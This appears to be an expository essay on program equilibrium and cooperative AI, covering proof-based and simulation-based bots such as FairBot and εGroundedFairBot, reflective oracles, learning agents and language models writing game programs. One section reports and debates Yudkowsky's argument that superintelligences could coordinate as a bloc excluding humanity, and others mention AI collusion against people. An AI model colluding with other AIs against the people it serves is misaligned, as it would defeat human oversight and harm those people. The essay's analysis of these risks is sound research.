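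Leike and colleagues illustrated this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player thinks the other will cooperate until some particular round, or until somebody defects, and then defect for good. The best response is to cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and defect from then on. That is a strategy of the same kind, so the set of these strategies contains its own best responses. It no longer does if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move. A learner usually has to be more powerful than whatever it learns about, and AIXI has the same problem.

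Reflective oracles let learners model one another as equals. Leike and colleagues studied the set of all strategies that a machine with a reflective oracle can compute. This set contains every strategy that an ordinary computer can follow, as well as the best responses to beliefs about which strategies in the set other agents are using.

They also showed that a program can approximate a reflective oracle. The program lists all possible questions and guesses the probability of a yes to the first few. It checks whether the guesses are consistent by running the machines for a limited time, then adds more questions and makes its guesses more precise. If it can't do this consistently, it goes back and changes earlier guesses. The guesses approach the answers of a reflective oracle, but nobody can tell how close they are at any point.

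A grain of truth isn't enough if the agents don't know what game they are playing. Suppose two agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the time, though it could win every time by always playing heads. The second could win every time by adapting to the first's pattern. But if each is sufficiently convinced that any departure from its routine would mean getting nothing forever, neither will try another strategy and discover that it could do better.

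Agents avoid this trap if they use Thompson sampling, in which they pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act for a while as though it were true. This makes them explore enough to learn what works. Leike and colleagues proved that such agents come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable environment, but they may still not cooperate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, points out that permanent defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the outcome depends on chance and on the agents' initial beliefs.

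Two groups developed the work further in 2025. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game, and they supplied one. They were surprised that the players settle into equilibria with random choices, since nothing in the players' beliefs requires them to randomise. However, all the players must share the same oracle, and it is hard to see why AIs from different developers would.

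*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a group mostly at Google, also uses reflective oracles, but its agents do cooperate with their copies. Each agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and treats what it learns about itself as evidence about similar agents. If it sees itself cooperating, it expects a similar agent to cooperate too, without having to read that agent's code. Two similar programs take less space to describe together than two different ones, so a learner that prefers short descriptions starts out expecting some resemblance between itself and others, a resemblance that Hofstadter had to assume.

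The Google group started from wanting AI systems to work with people and other AIs, and even to represent people in negotiations, rather than from a question about a single agent. It argues that ordinary training methods fail when the other agents are also learning.

### One bloc or many governable AIs

Yudkowsky concluded that theorems about cooperation between AIs support the singleton premise. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he argued that superintelligences able to reason about each other's code would coordinate without humans, who can't reason reliably about such code. He expected that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other but not with humanity. They would in effect act as one, so people could not stay safe by playing them off against one another.

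Such a bloc could be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, since a singleton may contain many agents with their own goals. If AIs advanced together, as Hanson expected, twenty of them could form such a bloc and leave people as powerless as a single AI that jumped ahead would.

The theorems support part of this argument by showing that programs written by different designers can cooperate in a single round, without an enforcer or any shared history. The experiments by Duclaux and colleagues suggest that such programs could do so even with incomplete knowledge of each other. We should also expect superintelligences to find better methods than people have.

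But the theorems don't show that AIs will form a bloc. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium when programs can read each other. The twenty AIs would also have to agree on how to divide what they took, and commitment races could set them against each other. Yudkowsky thought they could work with probabilities about each other's code, but Demski objected that Löb's theorem has no counterpart for probabilities.

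The theorems also don't exclude people. FairBot cooperates with anything that provably cooperates with it, including a program that people have written to act for them. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on the separate claim that people could neither understand the AIs' code nor offer comparable proof of their own intentions.

If people can do these things, the same results could make a world of many AIs easier to govern. Independent powers could stop an arms race without a singleton if each used a program that would restrain itself when given proof that the others would too. Critch, Dennis and Russell drew a similar lesson for institutions. Critch has also criticised alignment research for concentrating on a single AI.

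In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gave the example of a charity that publishes the source code of the AI system it uses to decide how much to give to other charities. He thought governments already have some of this transparency, because they publish their laws and constitutions, and a policy such as refusing to negotiate with terrorists works rather like a line of code. He saw this as some evidence that AI systems could be transparent in similar ways.

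Transparency is voluntary, though, and Oesterheld noted that firms whose programs trade against each other usually prefer to keep them secret. Both readings assume that AIs able to verify each other can make reliable agreements, but they differ over whether people could check those agreements too. The incentive LaVictoire described for AIs to be simple and easy to verify helps people only if they can also understand the code that AIs find easy to verify.

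## Programs that simulate each other instead of proving

FairBot and DupocBot cooperate only if they can prove that their opponent will cooperate, and such a proof may be impossible if the opponent is a large neural network, for example. Running a program is usually easier than proving something about it, but two programs that always run each other never finish. Oesterheld (2018) solved this problem in *Robust program equilibrium* by giving each program a small chance of cooperating without running the other.

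### A random way out of the loop

His program is called εGroundedFairBot, where ε (epsilon) is a small probability:

```
εGroundedFairBot(opponent's source code):
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run the opponent against εGroundedFairBot
        and copy its action
```

Suppose two copies play each other with ε = 0.1. The first cooperates at once with probability 10%. Otherwise it runs the second, which also cooperates at once with probability 10% and otherwise runs the first again, and so on. The probability that this chain contains more than n programs is 0.9ⁿ. For n = 50 this is about 0.5%, and it approaches zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. Its average length is 1/ε = 10 programs, including the one that started it. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies the action of the program it ran, so the two copies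 always cooperate.

Against εGroundedFairBot, a program that always defects gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise. Its average is 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε, which is less than 2 whenever ε is below 1/2. Defecting with probability q doesn't help either, because the program gains q from its own defections but loses 2(1 − ε)q when εGroundedFairBot copies them. Two copies of εGroundedFairBot are therefore a program equilibrium.

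| ε | Average length of the chain between two copies | DefectBot's average payoff | εGroundedFairBot's average payoff against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.002 | 0.999 |

Oesterheld compared εGroundedFairBot to tit-for-tat. Cooperating without simulating the opponent corresponds to tit-for-tat's cooperation in the first round of a repeated game, and copying the opponent's simulated action corresponds to its copying in later rounds. Both strategies can be exploited only slightly, since tit-for-tat loses to a constant defector only in the first round and εGroundedFairBot loses only when it cooperates without simulating the opponent.

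He extended the method to other two-player games. Any strategy for a repeated game that responds only to the opponent's last move can be turned into a program for a single round, and the program is exactly as exploitable as the strategy.

*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* discusses NicerBot, a program from the period when MIRI was moving from proofs to reflective oracles. NicerBot is similar to εGroundedFairBot but has a different random step. It cooperates with a probability ε higher than the probability that it expects its opponent to cooperate. NicerBot is not a best response to itself, because with ε = 0.1, an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time already gets full cooperation and so averages 2.1. εGroundedFairBot avoids this problem because any reduction in its opponent's cooperation also reduces its own.

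An opponent can't tell whether εGroundedFairBot is simulating it or playing the real game, because it receives the same source code in both cases. This gives even a causal decision theorist a reason to cooperate, since cooperating in a simulation would cause εGroundedFairBot to cooperate in the real game. Neal's argument about Newcomb's problem therefore applies here, although it didn't apply to FairBot.

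### The costs of simulation

FairBot never cooperates with a defector, but εGroundedFairBot does so with probability ε. Reducing ε makes this rarer but lengthens the chain of simulations. In the interview with Oesterheld, Filan found it wasteful for two programs to run so many simulations before cooperating, when a proof would take the same amount of work whatever the value of ε. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could detect that every chain ends in cooperation, which each program then copies, and skip the simulations.

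Long chains are a problem if the opponent has a time limit. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for up to a second and defects if it has no answer by then. BudgetBot would cooperate with εGroundedFairBot, but not if the chain takes longer than that.

The same post describes two failed attempts to avoid nested simulations. The first program runs its opponent only against CooperateBot, and cooperates if the opponent does. An exploiter can pass this test and still defect against the program by cooperating only with programs that ignore their input. The second program edits a copy of its opponent's code, replacing every simulation of itself with "cooperate", and checks whether the edited copy could still defect. This works on εGroundedFairBot, but the program fails to cooperate with a copy of itself, which contains no simulations to replace.

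εGroundedFairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which Filan considered a flaw, as Barasz and colleagues did in FairBot. Oesterheld was less sure, because CooperateBot might be part of a deliberate strategy. A player could choose at random from a list of programs that starts with CooperateBot. The second program cooperates with opponents that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third with opponents that cooperate with the second, and so on. Exploiting CooperateBot gains 1 but loses the second program's cooperation, which is worth 2. It therefore doesn't pay if the second program is more than half as likely as CooperateBot.

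Oesterheld thought the right policy depends on who wrote the opponent. In a tournament full of hastily written programs, a program should exploit every CooperateBot it can recognise. But if the opponent's author has published on program equilibrium, an apparent CooperateBot is more likely to be a trap.

### Playing against programs that use proofs

Robust cooperation is more useful if programs that simulate can also cooperate with programs that search for proofs. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) showed that εGroundedFairBot, which simulates, and FairBot, which searches for proofs, cooperate with each other. He left out limits on proof length, which matter little here.

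| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □p → FairBot cooperates | FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent does |
| 2 | FairBot cooperates → p | εGroundedFairBot either cooperates at once or copies FairBot |
| 3 | □p → p | From lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | p | From line 3, by Löb's theorem |

FairBot finds the proof of p and cooperates, and εGroundedFairBot cooperates too. The argument resembles the one for two FairBots because εGroundedFairBot copies its opponent, so playing against it is like playing against oneself.

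To cooperate, CIMCIC needs only a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". That statement follows directly from εGroundedFairBot's code, without Löb's theorem, so these two programs cooperate too.

PrudentBot defects against εGroundedFairBot. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and εGroundedFairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. With ε = 0.1, PrudentBot's average payoff is 1.2 and εGroundedFairBot's is 0.9.

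Oesterheld fixed this by having PrudentBot require only a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. PA can prove such statements if we treat the random choice as an input. For ε = 1/8, for example, εGroundedFairBot can read three random bits and cooperate at once if all three are 0. Otherwise it copies DefectBot, so it defects with probability 7/8.

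With this change, any two of the four programs (FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and εGroundedFairBot) cooperate and form a program equilibrium, as long as ε is small enough. Two people who have never spoken can therefore choose different programs from these four and still cooperate, but only if their parameters are compatible. For example, a PrudentBot with θ = 0.95 would defect against an εGroundedFairBot with ε = 0.1. CliqueBot remains incompatible with all four.

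### More than two players

With three players, each program would naturally run both of the others. Each of those would then run two more, so the simulations would multiply faster than the random step could end them. Cooper and colleagues showed that if ε is below 1/2, the whole process finishes with probability only ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/9 for ε = 0.1.

Simulating one randomly chosen opponent is sometimes enough to sustain cooperation. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, each cooperator gives 1 to every player, including itself, and each defector keeps 2. If every program copies the action of a randomly chosen opponent, full cooperation is an equilibrium for ε up to 1/3. A program that sees a defection doesn't need to know who defected first, because its own defection hurts everyone.

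In another of their games, player 1 has to punish the right player. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives 3 to everyone, or defect and keep 8. Player 1 can fine one of them 3 and give it to the other. A player gains 5 by defecting, so it is deterred only if it would lose both 3 from the fine and 3 from the other player no longer cooperating. But if player 1 runs player 3's program and finds that it defects, player 3 may only be punishing player 2, so player 1 doesn't know whom to fine.

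Cooper and colleagues solved both problems by controlling the random numbers that simulated programs receive. Each program's input includes an endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and the first number below ε determines which round of an imaginary repeated game the program is in. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The third number is the first one below 0.1, so the program is in round 3:

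1. It runs all the programs, including itself, on the sequence that starts at 0.04. They are in round 1, so they act without simulating anyone.
2. It runs all the programs on the sequence that starts at 0.35. They are in round 2 and can respond to what happened in round 1.
3. It now has the history of two rounds and chooses its own action.

All the simulations stop at the same number, however many players there are. The program also has access to the whole history, so it can punish whoever defected first. It can follow strategies that εGroundedFairBot can't, such as grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection.

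A naive implementation repeats many simulations, because every simulated program simulates all the earlier rounds again. With three players and ten earlier rounds, it runs more than a million simulations, but only 30 of them are different. If the program stores their results, its average running time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε.

### Shared and private randomness

The results are best when all the real programs receive the same random sequence. They then simulate the same repeated game and differ only in the strategies they follow. Cooper and colleagues proved a folk theorem for this case, showing that such programs can sustain any combination of payoffs the players could produce together, as long as each player gets more than their punishment payoff.

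This covers some outcomes that Tennenholtz's folk theorem doesn't, because a shared sequence also lets players coordinate their random choices. For example, in the prisoner's dilemma where exploiting a cooperator is worth 10, players can use the sequence to decide who exploits whom.

The programs have to agree on how to use the sequence, though. Filan pointed out that there are many public sources of randomness and no obvious way to settle on one. Oesterheld accepted this as a drawback of the new method that εGroundedFairBot doesn't have. If the programs use slightly different values of ε, they still finish, but they no longer correspond to players in a repeated game.

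The players could also create a shared sequence themselves. Each would put a random string in their program, and the programs would combine the strings. If one player's string is truly random, the others can't bias the result by choosing theirs. But a finite string can produce only finitely many rounds, and a program that detected the last possible round could safely defect in it.

Programs must also avoid private random numbers, because other programs could not predict how they would use them. The programs in the folk theorem punish any program that uses private random numbers. This can be awkward when a program needs a secret, such as a password. In Oesterheld's example, if the password comes from the shared sequence, everyone can work it out, and only the threat of punishment stops others from using it.

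Without a shared sequence of random numbers, each program has to simulate the others using its own. One program may simulate a game in which Alice defects and everyone punishes her, while another simulates a game in which everyone cooperates. Oesterheld called these simulated games "complete fiction". When the programs then act, only one of them punishes Alice.

Cooper and colleagues used a game in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces to show how a player can take advantage of this. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects usually gets 14 and leaves the cooperators with nothing. But if two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does. Two pirates can therefore deter the third from defecting, but only if both hire the lawyer.

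Suppose pirate 1 defects three quarters of the time and bases the choice on a random number that stays the same throughout another program's simulations. Each of the other two pirates then detects the defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of each other and of what pirate 1 actually does.

| What happens | Probability | Pirate 1 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both of the others hire the lawyer | 9/16 | 9 |
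| They don't both hire the lawyer, and pirate 1 defects | 21/64 | 14 |
| They don't both hire the lawyer, and pirate 1 cooperates | 7/64 | 10 |

Pirate 1 averages 10.75, more than the 10 it would get by cooperating. If the others responded by defecting instead, it would still average about 10.66. With a shared sequence, they would both hire the lawyer at the same time, and pirate 1 would have nothing to gain.

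No program that relies only on simulation can solve this problem without shared randomness, as long as it doesn't punish others by running forever. Cooper and colleagues proved this by treating the depth of a program's simulations as its round, since a program can detect only defections in earlier rounds than its own. Take the latest round that pirate 1 reaches at least three quarters of the time, and suppose it defects from then on. To deter it, pirate 2 must reach the next round at least three quarters of the time. But pirate 2 could then start defecting in that round, and to deter this, pirate 1 would have to reach a still later round at least three quarters of the time. This is a contradiction, because the first round was the latest that pirate 1 reaches that often.

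Tennenholtz's programs can sustain a payoff of 10 for each player because they compare the two programs' texts and always punish any difference. The folk theorem therefore doesn't hold in full for programs that simulate each other without shared randomness.

It does hold, apart from borderline cases, in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, because it then doesn't matter whether the punishments happen together. The prisoner's dilemma used here is such a game, since defecting always adds 1 to a player's own payoff and the other player's cooperation always adds 2. The game with the fines is another, and full cooperation is an equilibrium in it for ε below 1/6.

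Other ways of simulating can sustain further outcomes. In a trust game, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives $6 and can either return $4 or keep everything. Player 2 submits a program that always returns the $4. Player 1's program runs it twice with different random numbers and sends the $3 only if both runs return $4. If player 2 submitted a program that kept everything a quarter of the time, player 1 would send the money only 9/16 of the time, and player 2's average would fall from $2 to about $1.69. If player 1's program ran it only once, player 2's average would rise to $2.25. Nobody has yet worked out exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain without shared randomness.

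### Choosing between proofs and simulation

Simulation is more practical than proof if the opponent is hard to analyse. Cooper and colleagues suggested that the programs could be prompts that people write for language models. Proving how a model will respond to a prompt may be impossible, but anyone with access to the model can run it. Simulation doesn't require reading the code, so a company could let others run its system without showing them how it works. They would need some assurance that the company will use the same system in the real game.

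Proofs are preferable when being exploited would mean a large loss. In the prisoner's dilemma here, cooperating with a defector yields 1 less than defecting, so εGroundedFairBot loses ε on average against a defector. If the difference were 1,000, even ε = 0.01 would mean an average loss of 10. Reducing that loss to 0.1 would require ε = 0.0001, and two copies of the bot would then need chains of 10,000 programs on average. Proofs also suit groups that need to punish a defector together but have no shared source of randomness, provided that the programs are simple enough to analyse.

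A program could also use both methods. Filan suggested looking for a proof first and falling back on simulation if there isn't one. Oesterheld expected that some mixture of the two would yield a full folk theorem for proof-based programs that share a random sequence, but nobody had published a proof of this.

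## How the work reached cooperative AI

Cooperative AI is the study of how to get AI systems, and people through them, to reach jointly beneficial outcomes. A few researchers brought program equilibrium and related decision theory into this field, including Critch, who left MIRI for the University of California, Berkeley, and Oesterheld, who moved from the Center on Long-Term Risk to Carnegie Mellon University. Most of the field's methods, however, come from multi-agent learning and ordinary game theory.

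### Why aligning each AI is not enough

In 2020 Critch and the machine-learning researcher David Krueger wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, or ARCHES. Later that year Critch published scores for ten areas of AI research, based mostly on his two years of work on ARCHES. One score was for how much an area could help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad, which he called existential safety. Another was for how much a researcher would learn from the area about such risks. He also labelled each area by the simplest combination of people and AIs to which it applies. These are six of the ten:

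| Research area | Simplest setting | Existential safety | Educational value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | No people, one AI | 3/10 | 8/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (several AIs learn by trial and error in a shared environment) | No people, several AIs | 2/10 | 6/10 |
| Preference learning | One person, one AI | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model) | One person, one AI | 8/10 | 6/10 |
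| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | Several people, one AI | 7/10 | 7/10 |
| Accountability | Several people, several AIs | 8/10 | 3/10 |

Agent foundations is the study of basic definitions and theorems about agents, including those of decision theory and game theory. Critch's label for it refers only to the simplest setting, and most of MIRI's open problems concerned one agent at a time. The label seems to fit FairBot and Critch's own DupocBot less well, since both need an opponent.

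Critch gave agent foundations the highest educational score of all ten areas because he thought it did most to expose faulty assumptions about safety. Its safety score was low because knowledge about agents can also do harm. For example, advertisers could use it to manipulate people, and developers to build a powerful decision-making system with bad goals. He thought work aimed at specific ethical problems could still be extremely helpful. He estimated that about half of the world's progress in the area came from MIRI, and named Conitzer's group at Duke University and Joseph Halpern's at Cornell as the other main sources of valuable recent work.

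About half of his reason for writing was a worry that aligning one AI with one person would not make the world safe. Many alignment researchers, himself included, saw work on that problem as a first step towards handling many people and many AIs. He pointed out that researchers who made AI more capable had also seen their work as a first step and left safety for later. He wanted computer scientists to work out in advance how AI could meet rules that society was likely to demand, so that companies would find it harder to dismiss those rules as impossible.

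Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a score of 2/10, so he was not simply asking for more research on groups of AIs. He expected companies to use it mainly to run fleets of fast-moving machines. Even research on cooperation between AIs could help machines cooperate at the expense of people.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives a simple example of how AIs with nearly the right goals can fail together. Two AIs each provide one part of a service and choose its quality, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part, and people care only about the quality of the whole. Each AI also values that quality, but gets a bonus of 4 if its own part is worse, or 2 if the parts are equally good.

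If both choose 7, each gets 9. An AI that drops to 6 gets 6 plus the bonus of 4, or 10. If both choose 6, each gets 8, and an AI that drops to 5 gets 9. The same temptation exists at every level above 0, so in the only equilibrium both choose 0 and get 2. With more levels of quality, the result is the same even if the bonus is arbitrarily small compared with the value of the service.

Programs that read each other's code could solve this problem. Suppose both players submit a program that chooses 7 against an exact copy of itself and 0 against anything else. Each player then gets 9, and a player who switches to another program gets at most 2.

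### The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) set out a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk on preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems, such as wars and threats that are carried out. Clifton wanted to know which distributions of power carried the least risk. He was not sure that a single dominant power would be safer, though it seemed safer at first because it would have nobody to fight.

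He expected AIs to differ from human negotiators in their ability to make binding commitments, to modify themselves or build successors, and to model each other. MIRI and the community around it had worked on all of these. The agenda's section on open-source game theory cites Tennenholtz, Critch, and LaVictoire and colleagues. The last part of the agenda covers decision theory, including choices that are linked even though neither affects the other.

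Clifton described open-source game theory as in its infancy. Most of the work covered two-player, single-round games, and nobody knew how to construct cooperative programs automatically for games in general. He also asked when agents would want to reveal their code, and what they could achieve by revealing only part of it.

In one of his examples, two robots play a prisoner's dilemma by pressing buttons after reading each other's source code. Even if one robot proves that the other's program outputs "cooperate", the other robot's arm might press a different button. FairBot's guarantee covers only the program, so the robots also need some way to check that the program controls the arm.

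Greater transparency could make commitment races worse or better. In the game of Chicken, a driver has more reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen. But a country that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device before the rival finishes building it. Clifton suggested studying real cases of mutual inspection, such as the Treaty on Open Skies, whose members let each other fly over their territory. He also warned that a better understanding of commitment might make threats more effective.

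### Carnegie Mellon

Conitzer moved from Duke to Carnegie Mellon, where he founded a laboratory for the foundations of cooperative AI. He and Oesterheld presented their agenda at a leading AI conference in 2023, with funding from the Cooperative AI Foundation and Polaris Ventures. They argued that game theory needs new foundations for AI agents, because software can do things people can't, such as share its code or face an exact copy of itself.

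They illustrated the use of shared code with two charitable funds that each have $10,000 to give away. Both value each dollar spent against global warming at 2. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 and doesn't care about the other town. These are the payoffs in units of 10,000:

| | Second fund gives to climate | Second fund gives to its town |
|---|---|---|
| **First fund gives to climate** | 4 each | 2 for the first, 5 for the second |
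| **First fund gives to its town** | 5 for the first, 2 for the second | 3 each |

This is the usual prisoner's dilemma with 2 added to every payoff. If AI systems with public code manage the funds, for instance because donors demand it, the funds can both give to climate. They probably couldn't do this with CliqueBot, because each system would contain code about its own town. Conitzer and Oesterheld presented the proof-based programs of Barasz and colleagues and of Critch as an answer to this problem, and εGroundedFairBot as an even simpler one.

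Conitzer and Oesterheld also described a gap in this approach. A program equilibrium shows which programs rational designers could submit, but not how an agent should learn or reason for itself. They wanted a learning system that could discover on its own that a program like εGroundedFairBot would work.

Other parts of the agenda come from mainstream game theory. In his lecture slides *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, Conitzer describes a method he developed with Yuan Deng, in which two players write their programs by taking turns to add a line, which they can't later remove. Each line reads "with probability 40%, cooperate", and a program defects if it reaches its end without cooperating.

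Suppose Red adds the first line and Blue then refuses to add one. Red stops too, so Red cooperates 40% of the time and Blue gets at most 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. If Blue stops after Red's second line instead, it gets 1.88, and after the third, 1.93. These are all less than the 2 that both players approach if they keep going. The steps have to be small, because if Red's first line committed it to cooperating 60% of the time, Blue could stop immediately and get 2.2.

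The agenda also covers how an AI that may be in a simulation should estimate the probability that it is, a problem philosophers have discussed for decades. Conitzer and Oesterheld's example is a car whose AI wakes up only when the driver makes a serious mistake and remembers nothing afterwards. Half of drivers are good and make one such mistake, while the rest are bad and make two. Some philosophers think that when the AI wakes up, it should put the probability that the driver is good at 1/2. Others think it should be 1/3, because bad drivers account for two thirds of all awakenings.

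The right answer seems to depend on the AI's decision theory. Suppose at each awakening the AI can accept a bet that wins 11 if the driver is good and loses 10 if the driver is bad. Always accepting wins 11 with a good driver and loses 20 with a bad one, so it is a mistake.

| Chance that the driver is good | Decision theory | Expected result of accepting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Causal | ½ × 11 − ½ × 10 = 0.5 | Accept |
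| 1/2 | Evidential | ½ × 11 − ½ × 20 = −4.5 | Refuse |
| 1/3 | Causal | ⅓ × 11 − ⅔ × 10 = −3 | Refuse |

The evidential agent counts the loss twice because accepting now is evidence that it also accepts at the other awakening. An agent playing against εGroundedFairBot faces a similar question.

The groups had come to work closely together. Conitzer's slides also list Demski as a co-author of work on playing against a copy, and Critch and Stuart Russell as co-authors of work on agents that forget.

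### How much of the field comes from MIRI

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out the scope of the new field. Seven of the eight authors worked at the AI company DeepMind. They said they were especially impressed by deep learning and reinforcement learning, and their review of earlier work concentrated on multi-agent research. That research goes back to the 1970s and covers simulated societies, auctions, automated negotiation and, more recently, agents that learn to communicate.

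Dafoe and colleagues divided the abilities needed for cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Program equilibrium is mainly about commitment. In one of their examples, a driver blocking the road while waiting for a parking space would let other cars pass if their drivers could commit to not taking the space. Like Critch, Dafoe and colleagues distinguished aligning a machine with its user from cooperation between several users, and thought society needs both.

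The influence of MIRI's work is easier to trace in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Its 44 authors include Clifton, Oesterheld, Conitzer and Michael Dennis, who had written about DupocBot with Critch. Hughes and two others from the DeepMind paper also contributed. None of the 44 listed MIRI as an affiliation.

Hammond and colleagues discuss how AIs might come to trust each other, and cite nine works on this, including Barasz and colleagues. They cite Barasz and colleagues again on cooperation between similar agents, and Kokotajlo on commitment races. They also write that the ability of agents to read each other's code "has yet to find practical applications".

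These topics take up a small part of a long report on miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and most of its evidence is of a different kind. In one benchmark from 2024, groups of language models managed a shared fishery, pasture or source of pollution, and even the best model exhausted the resource in nearly half of cases. Another example is German petrol stations, which began using pricing algorithms in 2017. Profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations, probably because the algorithms had learned to avoid competing, a form of cooperation that hurt drivers.

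Recent technical papers also draw on Critch's later work. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) includes a short history of commitments based on source code, which begins with Tennenholtz and cites Critch and colleagues for the surprising results that full transparency can produce.

MIRI's theorem has become a standard reference in cooperative AI for one way of establishing trust, though the field would exist without it. The study of programs that read each other could also have reached the field through Tennenholtz's work alone. MIRI and its collaborators contributed a way for independently written programs to cooperate, as well as several of the researchers who kept working on the problem.

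### Agents that learn

FairBot's designers wrote its rule by hand, whereas modern AI systems learn their behaviour. Conitzer and Oesterheld noted that standard learning algorithms usually find mutual defection in program games, because this equilibrium is simpler. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), Adrian Hutter got better results with learners that could predict each other's actions and took into account their influence on what the opponent learned. These learners reliably came to cooperate in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. They had much more trouble in Chicken, where each tried to steer the other towards the equilibrium it preferred, and sometimes both got the worst outcome.

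In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld and four co-authors studied agents that see only a single number measuring how different they are from each other. They proved that this can be enough for the same cooperative outcomes as full access to each other's code, and found that agents could learn to cooperate using simple machine-learning methods.

In a small example, one number is enough for the players to cooperate. Each player chooses a threshold between 0 and 1, and cooperates if the measured difference is no higher than its threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both choose 1, the gap is 0 and the measured difference never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate and each receive a payoff of 2.

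Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.8, leaving a gap of 0.2. This player now cooperates only if its error is at most 0.6, which happens 60% of the time. The other cooperates if its error is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time. The first player gains 0.4 by cooperating less often, but loses 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 because the other does too. Lowering the threshold further never gives the player more than 2, and at 0 it gets only 1. Neither player can gain by changing its threshold alone, so the original thresholds are an equilibrium.

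Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replaced programs with numbers that a learner can adjust gradually. Player i chooses a parameter θᵢ, and its opponent chooses θⱼ. Player i then cooperates with probability

σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 1/2. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player responds to the other's parameter. If γ is 0, the players ignore each other's parameters. Each player learns by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing its parameter slightly in whichever direction increases its own payoff.

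In the usual prisoner's dilemma, a player's average payoff is 1, plus twice the probability that the opponent cooperates, minus the probability that the player cooperates. Suppose both parameters start at 0. If a player raises its parameter enough to cooperate 1 percentage point more often, it loses 0.01. Its opponent then cooperates γ percentage points more often, which gains the player 0.02γ. Both players therefore learn to cooperate more if γ is above 1/2, and less if it is below.

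The threshold is 3/7 when the payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. Todorov and colleagues tested 100 values of γ in each of four games, with 20 random starts for each value. The learners switched from defection to cooperation close to the predicted threshold.

Players that learn to cooperate are not necessarily at an equilibrium. In the same prisoner's dilemma, with γ = 0.7 and parameters limited to between −5 and 5, two players with parameters at 5 almost always cooperate and get about 3 each. If one of them jumps to −5, it cooperates only 18% of the time while its opponent still cooperates 82% of the time, so it gets about 3.9. Gradient ascent misses this jump because it takes only small steps. With γ = 1.5, the same jump would make the opponent defect most of the time, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

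The players in these experiments can't choose how to respond to each other, because Todorov and colleagues fixed γ. This assumption explains much of the result, since when one player cooperates more, its opponent automatically does too. The researchers therefore also let small neural networks learn how to respond. When the networks started with a coupling of 1.5, they reached high payoffs. When they started with no response to either parameter, they didn't reliably learn to cooperate. They could have cooperated, but small changes that improved a player's own payoff often didn't lead them to.

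### Language models that write programs

A language model can play a program game by writing a program, which is much easier to read than the model itself. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand such programs. They asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

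The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, predicted correctly 87.6% of the time. It still got 84.2% right when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so that a strategy's name could not reveal its behaviour. Programs that chose at random were harder to predict. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are far better at understanding code.

In the next experiment, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played a game against each other. There were ten stages, each with ten rounds of the game. The programs could read each other's code while playing, and between stages each agent could read its opponent's last program and revise its own.

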